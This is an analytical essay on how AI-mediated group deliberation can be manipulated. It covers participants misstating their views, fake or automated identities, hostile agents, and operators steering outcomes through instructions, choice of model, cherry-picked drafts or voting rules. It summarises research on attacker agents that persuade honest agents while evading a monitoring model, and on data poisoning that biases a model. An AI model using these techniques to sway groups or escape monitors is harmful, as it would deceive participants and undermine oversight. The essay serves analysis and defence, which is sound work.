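Participants might gain influence by exaggerating their objections, because minority views gained extra weight after the critiques in the 2024 experiments. If the amount of objection caused that, members of the majority could also gain weight by objecting more. But the participants in those experiments had no political stake in the result, and the researchers did not test whether insincere objections carry as much weight as sincere ones.

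The final vote between the original statement and the revised one limits what a critic can gain. If three of the five prefer the original, the critic gains nothing. The vote has only two options, so if a majority decides it and the process ends there, nobody can benefit by voting dishonestly. A critic can therefore get a review clause only if most of the group would accept it.

The protection depends on the vote being final. If more rounds follow, someone could vote down an acceptable revision in the hope of a better one. If the operator uses a single chatbot and publishes its revision without a vote, the protection disappears.

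### Could someone work out what to write?

Participants would find it difficult to gain by misstating their views because they don't know what the others have written or how the model will rank the candidate statements on their behalf, and the same text may lead to different drafts on another run. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the Habermas Machine assumes sincere input, and they consider the effects of strategic behaviour hard to predict in such a complex system. They also warn that some people may learn to manipulate it through repeated use.

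A participant could learn faster by rehearsing on a copy of the system. They could invent plausible opinions for the rest of the group, run the system many times with honest and dishonest versions of their own opinion, and count how often each version produces the statement they want. Randomness in the drafts would slow this down but not prevent it. If the lie raises the chance of success from 40% to 50%, a hundred runs of each version would usually fail to show a clear difference, but a thousand would almost always show one.

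However, the copy needs to be accurate. Boehmer and colleagues used GPT-4o in two set-ups to predict how much people would like statements, and the two sets of predictions were only weakly correlated. A participant who has the right model but the wrong instructions might therefore learn a tactic that fails on the real system.

If operators publish the model and its instructions, outsiders can check the process, but manipulators can also build a better copy of the model. Tessler and colleagues suggest showing participants their predicted rankings so that they can correct them. That would help people whose rankings the model gets wrong, which seems to me a strong reason to do it, but it would also show liars immediately whether a change of wording had worked.

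On Habermolt, the platform where AI agents deliberate for their users, a participant could keep trying different rankings until the winner changed. Users can see how the agents have ranked the candidates and can edit their own agent's ranking at any time, and the platform then recalculates the winner. They can also connect an outside agent with their own instructions. Low and colleagues report no such tactics, and only 8 of 91 users of the platform's own agents had ever revised an opinion. But since the platform doesn't record why someone makes an edit, a tactical change would look like an ordinary correction.

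Participants could also ask a chatbot for advice on misstating their views. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of whether language models can find false ballots that benefit a voter. The test has 600 five-person elections, and in half of them one voter can gain by misreporting. A random ballot succeeds in 22% of that half, so a useful adviser would have to do much better. The researchers have published the test and its baselines but no results for language models. The test covers five voting rules, which do not include the Schulze method.

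Some evidence comes from other settings. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026), simulated participants ranked possible partners, knowing everyone's preferences. Under the Boston mechanism, which gives priority to people who list an option first, some got better matches by lying. Under a more complicated procedure called EADA, their lies often left them worse off. The experiment could not establish whether they had misunderstood the rules or strategized too much.

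*Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) tested eight models as advisers who would benefit if the listener overestimated some quantity. Without special instructions, the models reported the true value plus a constant amount. A listener who knows that amount can subtract it to recover the true value. A mediator could try to discount exaggeration in the same way, but people exaggerate by different amounts, so discounting everyone's objections equally would penalise honest participants.

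### No direct experiments yet

None of these studies, and apparently no other published experiment, had people or models simulating people misstate their views to an LLM mediator to get a statement they prefer. The size of the effect is therefore unknown, and evidence from ordinary elections is a poor substitute because the mediator also writes the options.

Researchers have mostly set the problem aside. *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation* (Briman, Shapiro and Talmon, 2025) simulates an AI mediator that suggests compromise texts between groups. It assumes the mediator knows every participant's ideal text, and leaves strategic misreporting for future work. Low and colleagues worried that Habermolt's agents, which both write and rank candidate statements, might write to win instead of to represent their users. But the platform's method produced more representative statements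 than methods that separated writing from ranking. This is mildly reassuring about agents with ordinary instructions, but the comparison included no agents told to win.

### Can a system make honesty the best policy?

Economists call a system incentive-compatible if participants do best by being honest. No published design seems to achieve this for a mediator that turns free-text opinions into one group statement. The closest designs rely on payments or on facts that someone can check.

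*Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), a survey of the field, describes an auction in which bidders, each represented by a language model, pay for influence over the wording of a shared text. Honest bidding is the best strategy if a higher bid never reduces a bidder's influence and the payments follow a particular formula. The auction could suit advertisers who share a page, but in a public deliberation it would sell influence to whoever could afford it.

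Della Penna (2026), in *Beyond Self-Resolution*, considers paid advisers who write free-text reports. An adviser may influence the decision, but their pay depends on evidence they can't influence, such as a later audit. Honesty is worthwhile for the adviser if

γ > D + 2Lε

Here γ is how much more honest advice earns under ideal scoring, and D is the adviser's own stake in the decision. The last term accounts for any remaining effect of the report on its own score, where ε measures the size of that effect and L measures how strongly pay depends on the score. The scheme doesn't fit citizens, because they may have a large stake in a decision they have to live with, and no audit can establish what they really wanted. Della Penna also leaves the problems of collusion and false identities unsolved.

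*Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (2025) rewards sources by comparing their reports with each other, without using an answer key. That is reasonable for factual claims, where honest sources should tend to support one another. But someone with an unusual opinion about the voting age may be honest and still have no one who agrees with them.

A more modest aim is to limit what a liar can gain. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025), on training AI systems on a whole population's preferences, treats complete protection against misreporting as too restrictive and instead proves an upper bound on the benefit. *Large Language Models for Multi-Facility Location Mechanism Design* (2025) uses a language model to search for rules for deciding where to put public facilities under which lying brings little or no benefit in tests. Both can measure the gain because they work with simple preferences,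 such as a favourite option or a distance to travel. To set a similar limit for a mediator, researchers would first need to measure how much better one paragraph is than another for a participant.

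## Can fake or automated participants manufacture a consensus?

A Sybil attack, in which one person participates under many false identities, is more dangerous than a single participant lying about their own views. The rest of the group can outvote a lone liar, but someone with a hundred false identities can submit a hundred opinions and cast a hundred votes.

A better mediator doesn't solve the problem of fake participants. In the Habermas Machine experiments, the first group statements reflected majority and minority views roughly in proportion to their numbers. A mediator that does this will also represent invented opinions in proportion to their numbers. Unlike prompt injection, which makes the model misread its task, a Sybil attack supplies false input that the model processes correctly. The Schulze method's protection against clones doesn't help either, because it stops near-identical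 statements from gaining by their number but still counts every near-identical voter in full.

### How many fakes would it take?

Suppose 1,000 people join an open online process, with 550 for a proposal and 450 against. An opponent who adds 101 fake participants turns this into 551 against and 550 for. The fakes make up 101 of 1,101 participants, or about 9%. If the majority leads by m among N real participants, reversing it takes m + 1 fakes, and their share of the total is

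(m + 1) / (N + m + 1)

If 1,000 real participants split 510 to 490, an attacker can reverse the majority by adding 21 fake participants to the smaller side, about 2% of the new total. If they split 900 to 100, the attacker needs 801 fakes, or 44% of the new total.

Blocking agreement can take far fewer fake participants than reversing a majority. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 agree and the organisers require 73% support, as Camden's panel did. Reversing the majority would take 601 fakes, but 96 would push support below the threshold. The minimum-agreement score from the Israeli–Palestinian dialogues is even more vulnerable, because all the fakes can join the smallest group. If 18 of that group's 20 members agree, five fakes who disagree lower its support from 90% to 72%.

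These calculations apply to votes. When a model writes the result, fake participants might shift the wording from "most of us support" to "we are divided" well before they flip the majority. If the system merges statements from many small discussion groups, the result also depends on how the fake participants are distributed among them.

Automated agents make it easy to inflate a headcount. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where security researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 people, or nearly 90 agents per person. This doesn't prove that anyone meant to deceive, but a process that counted each agent as a separate person would greatly overstate how many people took part.

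### The emails to Southern California's air regulator

The strongest real case of suspected fake participation involved no LLM mediator. In June 2025, the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people, voted seven to five to reject rules that would have put fees on gas furnaces and water heaters to encourage electric ones. The board had received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, while most items on its agenda attract fewer than ten public comments.

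The Los Angeles Times used public records to trace the emails to CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered platform for advocacy campaigns (*Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments*, 2026). Matt Klink, the consultant who ran this campaign, is a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of the region's gas utility. He did not answer questions about who had paid for it.

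Agency staff tried to verify the senders by contacting 172 people whose names were on the emails, Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*. Five replied, of whom two confirmed that they had sent a message and three knew nothing about it. Even if those five were a random sample, the true share of people who knew nothing could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Staff were also suspicious because several messages came from a single CiviClick address but appeared to be from different people, and because in one message, the sender thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule that the agency itself had written. The agency said it could not reach a definite conclusion about the whole batch.

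After the story appeared, CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, told the Los Angeles Times that the company had not used AI to write these letters, though it offers such tools to clients. He would not explain how the company had produced them, citing confidentiality, and suggested that the three people might have forgotten. No one has proved that AI was involved, but consent matters more than authorship. The campaign was ordinary lobbying if 20,000 residents each agreed to send a ready-made letter, but it was a Sybil attack if someone used their names without asking, even if a person typed every word.

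It is also unclear whether the emails changed the outcome. Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the board, and Klink said the platform made "the ultimate difference", though a consultant has an interest in saying so. The first version of the story, which Government Technology republished as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, describes other pressures. A federal prosecutor had threatened to challenge the rules in court, and many of the roughly 250 people who joined the meeting worried about costs. Klink's campaign also pointed to opposition from almost 40 local governments. The emails could have been decisive, since the result would have been reversed if two board members had voted the other way, but the republished headline is stronger than the evidence supports.

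An LLM mediator might have made the suspected fraud harder to notice. If asked to summarise 20,000 emails, it would probably have reported strong opposition based on cost and left out the shared address and misplaced thank-you note that made staff suspicious.

The affair prompted a California bill, SB 1159. As introduced, it would have made clear that AI systems are not "members of the public" under open-meeting and public-records laws, and let agencies ignore AI-generated comments, according to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*. Legislators amended the bill, and the governor approved it on 30 September 2026 (GovBuddy's *SB 1159*, 2026). Under a rule like this, an agency would still have to work out which comments came from whom. Excluding everything a model helped to write would also shut out real people, because AI has made it easier for individuals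 to draft comments (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159*, 2026).

### What is known about AI swarms, and what is projected

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues describe a more capable attacker in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025; published in *Science* in 2026). They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions, need little human oversight and can work across platforms. On present evidence, the emails in California don't fit this definition. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) warns against treating AI-written content as proof of a swarm, and proposes measuring the degree to which each property is present.

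Some of the article's claims rest on things that have already happened. Language models have changed deeply held beliefs in laboratory experiments, and deepfakes appeared in the 2024 campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. A pro-Kremlin network copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit, apparently to get them into language models' training data. But Schroeder and colleagues also cite Russia's 2016 campaign on Twitter, where 1% of users saw 70% of the material and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout.

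The swarm is mostly a forecast. The article describes one operator running thousands of personas, testing millions of small wording changes, and creating the impression that people in very different communities agree. The Max Planck Society's *AI "swarms" could quietly threaten democracy* identifies this "synthetic consensus" as the central risk, more than any individual falsehood. Schroeder and colleagues call the swarm's harms conditional because they depend on how platforms and governments respond.

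The argument is that people judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to hold it, and that a crowd's judgement is only informative if its members judge independently. A standard statistical formula shows how much is at stake. If n people's errors have an average correlation of ρ, averaging their judgements is only as informative as averaging those of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent people. With 1,000 people and a correlation of just 0.1, that is about ten.

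A swarm could join a deliberation as fake participants, or it could influence real people through social media before they join. In the second case, every participant would be real and sincere, so identity checks would not detect the manipulation.

### When the participants are supposed to be automated

Habermolt's participants are AI agents by design. By May 2026, Low and colleagues had counted 159 agents and 2,404 opinions across 140 deliberations. Because users can connect outside agents, a script that represents no one could submit text in the same way as a legitimate delegate. A useful check would confirm that each agent represents a different person who has authorised it. Testing for human authorship would not help, because legitimate delegates are also AI agents.

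Agents can also produce a false consensus without an attacker. Habermolt's agents tended to write similar opinions, and the tendency was just as strong among outside agents, which presumably used a wider range of models. Longer user profiles didn't make the opinions more distinctive. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) found similar agreement in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, where agents representing invented people drafted rules for AI swarms. All 1,000 deliberations ended at the earliest possible round because the agents already agreed.

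To get real disagreement, the researchers gave the agents a budget to divide among four priorities. They measured influence by how close the group's budget came to the one each invented person wanted:

similarity = 100 − ½ × (sum of the differences between the two budgets, in percentage points)

If someone wants a split of 40, 30, 20 and 10 and the group settles on 25 each, the differences add up to 40, so the similarity is 80.

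Across 5,947 simulated deliberations, agents had more influence if their instructions told them to write more or cooperate less. They also had more influence when they spoke later or stated preferences in numbers. Of the five models tested, Claude Opus 5 gained the most influence and Mistral Large the least. A person could therefore gain an advantage with one honest agent by choosing the right model and telling it to cooperate less.

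The experiment is also a rare direct test of misstatement, since a language model wrote the group's policy and some agents were instructed to exaggerate. The exaggerating agents had more influence than agents that gave no numbers, but less than those that stated their numbers plainly. This may not hold for people, since both the exaggerators and their audience were models.

In a separate experiment with 746 people, most preferred to take part themselves, but they preferred having an agent in the discussion to giving their views to a single AI system.

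### Hostile agents in groups of language models

In *Believed but Not Said*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026) had ten agents, one or three of them hostile, discuss a factual question for 16 rounds. The hostile agents kept asserting the same false answer. After each round, the researchers privately asked the honest agents for their answers.

In *Persuasion from Within*, Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained their attacker to predict from old transcripts how the honest agents would respond, then had it practise against the simulated responses. During a debate, it drafted several messages and sent the one with the best predicted effect. This automates the rehearsal that a dishonest participant could do with a copy of the mediator.

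| Study | Task | Without hostile agents | With hostile agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Ten agents discuss a fact | 0.6% of honest agents end with the false answer | 44.8% with one attacker, 60.5% with three |
| Ju and colleagues | Three honest agents try to settle on the same number | 46% of games end in agreement | 14% with one attacker |
| Ju and colleagues | Three honest agents debate exam questions | 69% correct | 25% with one attacker |

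Adding honest agents barely helped in Huang and colleagues' experiment. On the same questions, an honest agent alone with an attacker ended up with the false answer 45.6% of the time, compared with 39.3% in the group of ten. Someone reading the discussion would have underestimated the attack's effect, because with three attackers, honest agents gave the false answer privately in 51.6% of turns but endorsed it openly in only 19.7%. Ju and colleagues' attacker was also hard to detect. A monitoring model flagged it in 13% of debates, compared with 59% for an earlier attack.

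These figures depend heavily on the set-up. *Insider Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Consensus Systems* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that agreement fell only from 95% to 83% in a preliminary version of the number game, which used GPT-4o agents and a simpler attacker.

Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, found that hostile agents mostly prevented agreement and rarely led the group to a bad value. But those agents were instructed to prevent agreement, so this is weak evidence that steering a group is hard. Ju and colleagues rewarded their debate attacker for getting the others to choose a particular wrong answer, and it often succeeded. Berdoz and colleagues also found that telling agents that hostile agents might exist reduced agreement even when there were none. The larger of their two models reached valid agreement in 75.4% of runs without this warning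 and 59.1% with it.

*Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tests the set-up closest to a single-chatbot mediator: one model read five others' answers and made the final decision. Most models coped with one or two hostile agents, but accuracy fell sharply when there were three. That is a failure on a factual question, but a mediator should generally follow three opinions out of five if all five participants are real. A single hostile agent also did more damage when it wrote at greater length, which is more worrying for mediation. The models were mostly of the GPT-4o generation, so newer ones may do better, though Anthis and colleagues found an advantage for wordiness with much more recent models.

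### Would people react in the same way?

The experiments with hostile agents are better evidence about AI delegates than about human participants. The agents either answered questions that had correct answers or tried to agree on an arbitrary number, and neither task is much like a political disagreement. In Huang and colleagues' groups, all the agents also ran on the same model, so they shared the same weaknesses. Human participants differ more from one another, and they can look something up or ask a friend. In the Habermas Machine, participants don't see each other's opinions, so fake participants could influence them only through the group statements it writes.

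People could also be easier to sway than models. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) found that models conformed to a majority 16.7% of the time when the majority belonged to their own group, compared with 13.3% otherwise. In a 1990 experiment with people, having a majority from their own group raised conformity from 32% to 58%. Fake participants who pose as members of a person's own political side might therefore sway that person more than these studies of agents suggest.

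*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) provides some direct evidence from groups that mixed people and AI agents. Agents with no special role changed the conventions that people settled on, through many small adjustments. Where agents made up a large share, the groups converged strongly, but on vaguer expressions, and people resisted the agents' suggestions least. A convention is easier to give up than a political conviction, so the effect on a real dispute could be smaller.

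### What the remedies cost

Choosing participants by lot works well against fakes if the organisers draw names from an official register, because an invented person isn't on it. A draw among volunteers offers less protection. If an attacker added 80 fake volunteers to a pool of 800 and the organisers drew 50 names, the fakes would get four or five seats on average. They could get more by claiming to belong to groups that are short of volunteers. The attacker would find it hard to fill those seats in live meetings, but a program could occupy them in a text-only process. The main drawback of choosing by lot is that it leaves out nearly everyone who wants a say.

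Some of the specialists Planning Magazine interviewed favour light identity checks, such as asking for a postcode, because people who fear a data leak may not comment at all. But anyone can look up a postcode. Requiring official documents would stop more fakes, but Schroeder and colleagues point out that millions of people online have no identification, and that dissidents and whistleblowers may need anonymity to speak safely.

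Proof-of-personhood systems are meant to show that each account belongs to a different human without revealing who that person is. World ID does this with biometric data. *Clear Human Web* (2026) proposes a system based on the European Union's digital identity wallet. This system would exclude people who live outside the EU or lack a suitable device, and a state could cut someone off by revoking their identity. A holder could still give the credential to a program, but the program would get no more identities than its owner has. That limit would suit a platform such as Habermolt, which could allow one agent per person without trying to ban automation.

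*Scarcity Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that such guarantees hold only to the extent that people cannot resell or share their credentials. At a hypothetical price of $50 each, the 101 identities needed to reverse the 550–450 majority would cost about $5,000. That would deter a prankster but probably not a company with millions at stake.

Organisers can instead let anyone join and look for signs of coordination, such as many accounts posting similar text at the same time. Language models make those signs easy to avoid. *TeleTwin* (2026) reports that bot detectors trained on older data lose accuracy against a simulated network of LLM-driven accounts, and that detectors of machine-written text are unreliable on short posts. Real campaigners also coordinate, so a detector can flag them by mistake. If it catches 80% of the 101 fakes and wrongly flags 5% of the 1,000 real participants, it removes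 81 fakes and 50 real people. If all 50 are supporters who used their union's template letter, the true majority stays ahead, but its lead shrinks from 100 to 30 with the 20 remaining fakes counted. With a true split of 510 to 490, losing those 50 supporters would reverse the result even if no fakes were left. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) recommends telling participants about the filtering and its criteria, and letting them appeal. This is fairer to people who are wrongly removed, but publishing the criteria also shows attackers what to avoid.

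The conflict between verification and anonymity is partly technical. A separate body can check someone's identity and issue a token, so that the deliberation platform sees only the token. But *Clear Human Web* warns that if someone collects new tokens just as they visit a site, the issuer and the site could compare records and narrow down who that person is. In a small group this might identify the person outright, which could be dangerous in a conflict.

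Organisers can let anyone contribute arguments anonymously but reserve the votes for a panel drawn from a register. Camden's trial came close to this, with an open first phase followed by a panel chosen by lot from volunteers. Fake participants could still flood the open stage, but if the organisers ignore how often each argument appears, one submitted 101 times counts once. The council would then not learn how many residents care, which it may have wanted to know.

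## Can the operator steer the outcome while appearing neutral?

Organisers check identities, filter out suspected fakes and draw the panel to protect the result, but these decisions also give them power over it. An operator sets the question, writes the model's instructions and decides which statement to publish, so they can steer the outcome without false identities or prompt injection. Participants can see only some of these choices, and most have an innocent explanation.

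### The question and the briefing

"Should we lower the voting age to 16?" and "Should 16-year-olds who work and pay tax be able to vote?" describe the same reform, but the second question contains an argument for it. Tessler and colleagues (2026) mention that even ordinary polls can be sensitive to wording. In a mediated deliberation, the wording can affect the result twice, because it influences what participants write and is also part of the models' input.

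An operator can also leave a question out. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) report that they reviewed 10,000 machine-written questions and kept about 5,500. An operator with a stake in the outcome could use such a review to drop a question on which they expected to lose, and participants would not know it had existed.

Participants can at least see a loaded question and object to its wording in their answers. Asking one doesn't count as manipulation if manipulation means departing from the announced rules.

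The operator has more room to steer the outcome through background material. Citizens' assemblies usually hear from experts, but a model could instead answer participants' questions from documents the operator has approved. Tessler and colleagues warn in the 2026 paper of a delicate balance between improving a discussion and "cooking the books". The 2024 experiments included no expert evidence, so they can't show how much a slanted briefing would change the outcome.

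An operator could influence a discussion by controlling which arguments a bot suggests. In *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025), a program called ArgumentBot joined ten-minute discussions among four or five people, in two experiments with 1,786 and 2,611 participants. It checked a list for arguments that nobody had raised, picked one at random so that each had the same chance, and asked whether the group had considered it. If an operator chose arguments by preference instead, or left awkward ones off the list, the bot would still seem to be filling gaps in the discussion.

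### Hidden instructions

*Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024) tested the effect of slanting an operator's instructions to a model. The researchers randomly assigned people to a liberal, conservative or neutral model, and created the slanted versions by adding a short instruction. On a political questionnaire, the neutral model declined to take a stance on 76% of the questions, the conservative model on 6% and the liberal model on none. Participants gave opinions on policy topics and divided a budget among four areas of government, before and after chatting with the model. The researchers concluded that a biased model can influence such decisions. Each person chatted with the model alone, however, so the size of the effect on a group statement remains unknown.

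An instruction can affect how an AI model treats an issue without mentioning that issue. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) audited "Explain this post", a feature of the social network X that uses the AI model Grok to give readers context for other people's posts. They ran X's published instructions five times on each of 78 posts, 39 in favour of abortion rights and 39 against. Grok gave three claims each time, for a total of 1,170, and another language model classified them.

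When a post was pro-choice, 35% of Grok's claims supported its stance and 10% opposed it. When a post was pro-life, most of the claims supported its stance and 4% opposed it. The researchers estimated that Grok was 24 percentage points more likely to support a post's stance if the post was pro-life than if it was pro-choice.

X's instructions contained four guidelines, so the researchers removed each in turn. The guideline to provide "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives" accounted for about 20 of the 24 points ("based" is internet slang for being unapologetically oneself). Without it, the remaining difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The guideline doesn't mention abortion, and someone who read it beforehand could easily have missed its effect. The audit covered a single topic and used posts from 2016, so the guideline may not have the same effect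 elsewhere. The audit also provides no evidence that X intended the tilt.

The operator of a mediator could steer the outcome with similarly innocent wording. In the voting age debate, an instruction to prefer proposals that "need no new legislation" would sound like ordinary practical advice, but it would favour lessons on voting over lowering the voting age to 16.

### The choice of model

Models differ in how they treat the same text, so an operator can also influence the result by choosing which model to use. Tsirtsis and colleagues had nine models from five families improve or draft social media posts on contested topics, with instructions to preserve the writer's voice and meaning. Classifiers scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), and the researchers compared the scores before and after editing. They focused on posts that stayed on the same side of the issue, since writers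 would probably notice a reversal.

The models still shifted opinions in consistent directions on most topics. They tended to move them towards gun control, marijuana legalisation and feminism, and away from atheism and the death penalty, according to the University of Oxford's *AI tools that can steer public opinion fall outside current regulation*.

An operator who wanted a helpful bias could run several models on sample opinions about the actual topic, keep the one that produced the most convenient statements, and truthfully say that they had used a reputable model with neutral instructions. This would work better than asking the models for their opinions, because the correlation between the opinion a model expressed and the bias it introduced was only moderate (0.41). On atheism, the models expressed positive views but made other people's posts less favourable to it. The models' biases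 were broadly similar, though, which limits what an operator can gain by switching.

An operator could also change the bias directly. When Tsirtsis and colleagues added an ideological viewpoint to the model's instructions, its edits shifted in the expected direction, and a sufficiently conservative viewpoint reversed its bias in favour of abortion. A shorter version of the paper, also called *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, concludes that simple changes to the instructions make such biases easy to control. This is good evidence that someone can deliberately bias a model's rewriting, although the researchers tested edits to single posts, not group statements. An honest operator can also use such instructions to reduce a bias once they have measured it.

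The model's supplier could bias it through the examples used for training. An outsider could do the same without the supplier's knowledge by planting slanted examples in the training data (data poisoning). Every operator who used the model would then pass on the bias, however honest their own instructions were.

### Choosing among the drafts

An operator can also exploit the ordinary variation between drafts. Suppose a tenth of the statements a model writes happen to lean the operator's way. If the drafts are independent of one another, the probability that at least one of n drafts does so is

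1 − 0.9ⁿ

The chance of getting at least one draft that suits the operator is 10% with a single draft, 81% with the 16 drafts used in the 2024 experiments, and about 97% with 32. An operator with 32 drafts can therefore nearly always find a suitable one, even though the model has no bias in their favour. They only have to choose the draft themselves instead of using the simulated election, and they might describe this as editorial review.

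A vote among the participants limits this power but doesn't remove it. If the ballot has four places, the operator could fill all of them with favourable drafts from about 40% of sets of 32 drafts, and from 99% of sets of 100. The vote would then decide only which version of the operator's preferred result won.

An operator who keeps the simulated election can still steer the outcome by repeating it. Each run produces new drafts and possibly a new winner. If one run in ten gives a winner the operator likes, 22 runs give a 90% chance of at least one such winner, and the Habermas Machine takes only seconds per statement. The operator can then publish that run in full, with its drafts, predicted rankings and vote count. An inspector would find that the published run followed every rule, and would see the discarded runs only if a public log recorded them.

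These figures are somewhat too high for real systems, because drafts by the same model from the same opinions resemble one another. If none of the plausible drafts favors the operator's preferred outcome, generating more won't help the operator.

### The counting rule and the moment to stop

The operator also chooses how to combine the rankings. Suppose the five people discussing the voting age rank three statements like this:

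| Number of people | Their ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 3 | Votes at 16, local trial, no change |
| 2 | Local trial, no change, votes at 16 |

Under the Schulze method, "votes at 16" wins because it beats each other statement three to two. Under the Borda count, with two points for a first place and one for a second, "local trial" wins by seven points to six. Both results are defensible, since the first follows the majority and the second avoids a statement that two people ranked last.

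An operator who sees the rankings before settling on a voting rule can choose the winner by choosing the rule, then find a respectable reason for it. With an LLM mediator, the operator doesn't have to wait for real ballots, because the reward model predicts the rankings in advance.

The operator can also steer the outcome by choosing when to stop. In the 2024 experiments, the critique round raised the weight of minority opinions from 0.29, which matched the minority's average share of a divided group, to 0.36. An operator who sides with the majority therefore has a reason to skip the critiques, and could plead lack of time. One who sides with the minority has a reason to hold them, and could point out that participants preferred the revised statement about two-thirds of the time. If the operator hasn't fixed the number of rounds beforehand, they can read each new statement and stop when they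 get one they like.

### Neutral facilitators that moved money

These examples show what an operator could do, but not how far a mediator shifts real decisions. Parisi and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured this in their charity experiments, although nobody was trying to steer the result. Each group of three discussed three of the nine charities at a time over three rounds, and groups that agreed more had more influence on the real donations.

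The first experiment, with 204 people, compared three models given the same short instructions. The second, with 675 people, compared two roles for one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with rounds that had no facilitator. In one role the model summarised the discussion, and in the other it stepped in when a problem arose. The instructions for both roles called it a neutral facilitator and told it not to introduce its own ideas.

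| Second experiment | No facilitator | Summarising facilitator | Problem-spotting facilitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rise in agreement (scale of 0 to 100) | 7.1 | 8.5 | 7.1 |
| Share for the Global Fund for Women, compared with no facilitator | – | 3.8 points lower | 5.5 points lower |
| Messages by participants per round | 15 | 14 | 14 |
| "I felt heard", average out of 5 | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |

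The differences in agreement were not statistically significant, but there were significant falls in the share for the Global Fund for Women, which supports women-led organisations. Groups with Gemini in the first experiment also gave more to an animal welfare charity than groups without a facilitator. That comparison is weaker because the first experiment had no rounds without a facilitator, so the baseline came from different people.

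Parisi and colleagues suggest that the facilitators shifted allocations by repeating unusual proposals. When a facilitator summarises the discussion, it may restate an extreme split, which makes the split seem more legitimate and gives the others a number to adjust from. In one conversation, a participant wanted to give 40% to each of two animal charities and 20% to housing for orphans. Another had chosen 50%, 50% and nothing for the orphans, but offered to change. The facilitator repeated the 50/50/0 split in three messages within about a minute, and the first participant was willing to accept it after hearing it once. However, the facilitator also asked whether anyone wanted to make a case for the orphans.

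This explanation fits the finding that the shifts were larger for charities where people's allocations varied more, since those discussions contained more extreme proposals to repeat. But it comes from reading transcripts, and the researchers didn't test what happens when a facilitator is barred from repeating numbers. The explanation also doesn't predict which charities will lose.

Many participants who preferred the facilitated rounds said the facilitator made sure everyone was heard. Yet the balance of contributions within groups barely changed, and ratings immediately after each round were no higher with a facilitator. An operator therefore can't use participants' approval as evidence that the facilitator was neutral.

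The analysis of individual charities was exploratory, and the researchers had not chosen the sample size for it. With nine charities and two facilitators, about one of the 18 comparisons would pass the usual 5% test by luck. The results for the Global Fund for Women pass a much stricter test (p < 0.001), so luck is an unlikely explanation, but a repeat experiment in which researchers predicted the shift in advance would be more convincing. The finding on agreement is also limited, because at least half the groups scored at or very near the maximum, which left a facilitator little to improve. The experiment had no human facilitator for comparison, so a person who summarised the same discussions might have shifted the money just as much.

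The shifts were accidental, so they are weak evidence of how far a determined operator could go. A facilitator told to repeat favourable numbers might have a larger effect, or participants might notice and resist. The experiments show that a model told to be neutral can still shift decisions, and that a measure of agreement can miss the effect entirely. An operator could exploit this without writing a biased instruction, by testing several neutral-sounding facilitators and using the one that shifts decisions the way they want. Anyone who later inspected that facilitator's instructions would find nothing wrong with them.

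A facilitator must sometimes influence decisions to be useful. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, gave 138 groups of three a hiring task in which they could identify the best candidate only by sharing what each member privately knew. The language-model facilitators, which didn't know the answer, summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and raised objections when a group seemed to agree too quickly. The share of groups that unanimously chose the right candidate rose from 32.6% to 56.5%.

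In that task, the influence can be judged beneficial because there is a correct answer. A dispute over charities or the voting age has no such answer, so the same techniques are harder to judge. For example, an operator could have the facilitator raise objections only when a group was about to agree on something the operator disliked, and each objection might still be reasonable.

### How small shifts add up

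A bias of a few points matters more if the model handles the same views repeatedly. Tsirtsis and colleagues studied this with a mathematical model of a social network in which an AI system edits what people post. At each step, everyone combines their original opinion with the edited opinions they see:

new opinion = λ × original opinion + (1 − λ) × average edited opinion

Here λ is a person's stubbornness, between 0 and 1. In the simplest version, the AI moves every opinion part of the way towards a position ν that it treats as neutral:

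edited opinion = m × opinion + (1 − m) × ν

Suppose the average opinion is 0.40, slightly against a proposal, while ν is 0.80 and m is 0.9. A single edit moves the average to 0.44. If everyone is equally stubborn and influence is evenly balanced, the long-run shift is this 0.04 multiplied by

(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

With λ = 0.3, the factor is about 1.9 and the average ends up near 0.48. With λ = 0.1, it is about 4.7 and the average reaches 0.59, so a population that was against the proposal now favours it. The researchers also simulated opinions on the network of connections among about 80,000 real Twitter users, using biases they had measured in a real model. In these simulations, the long-run shift was up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. Because the opinions were simulated, the result depends on whether people actually influence one another in this way.

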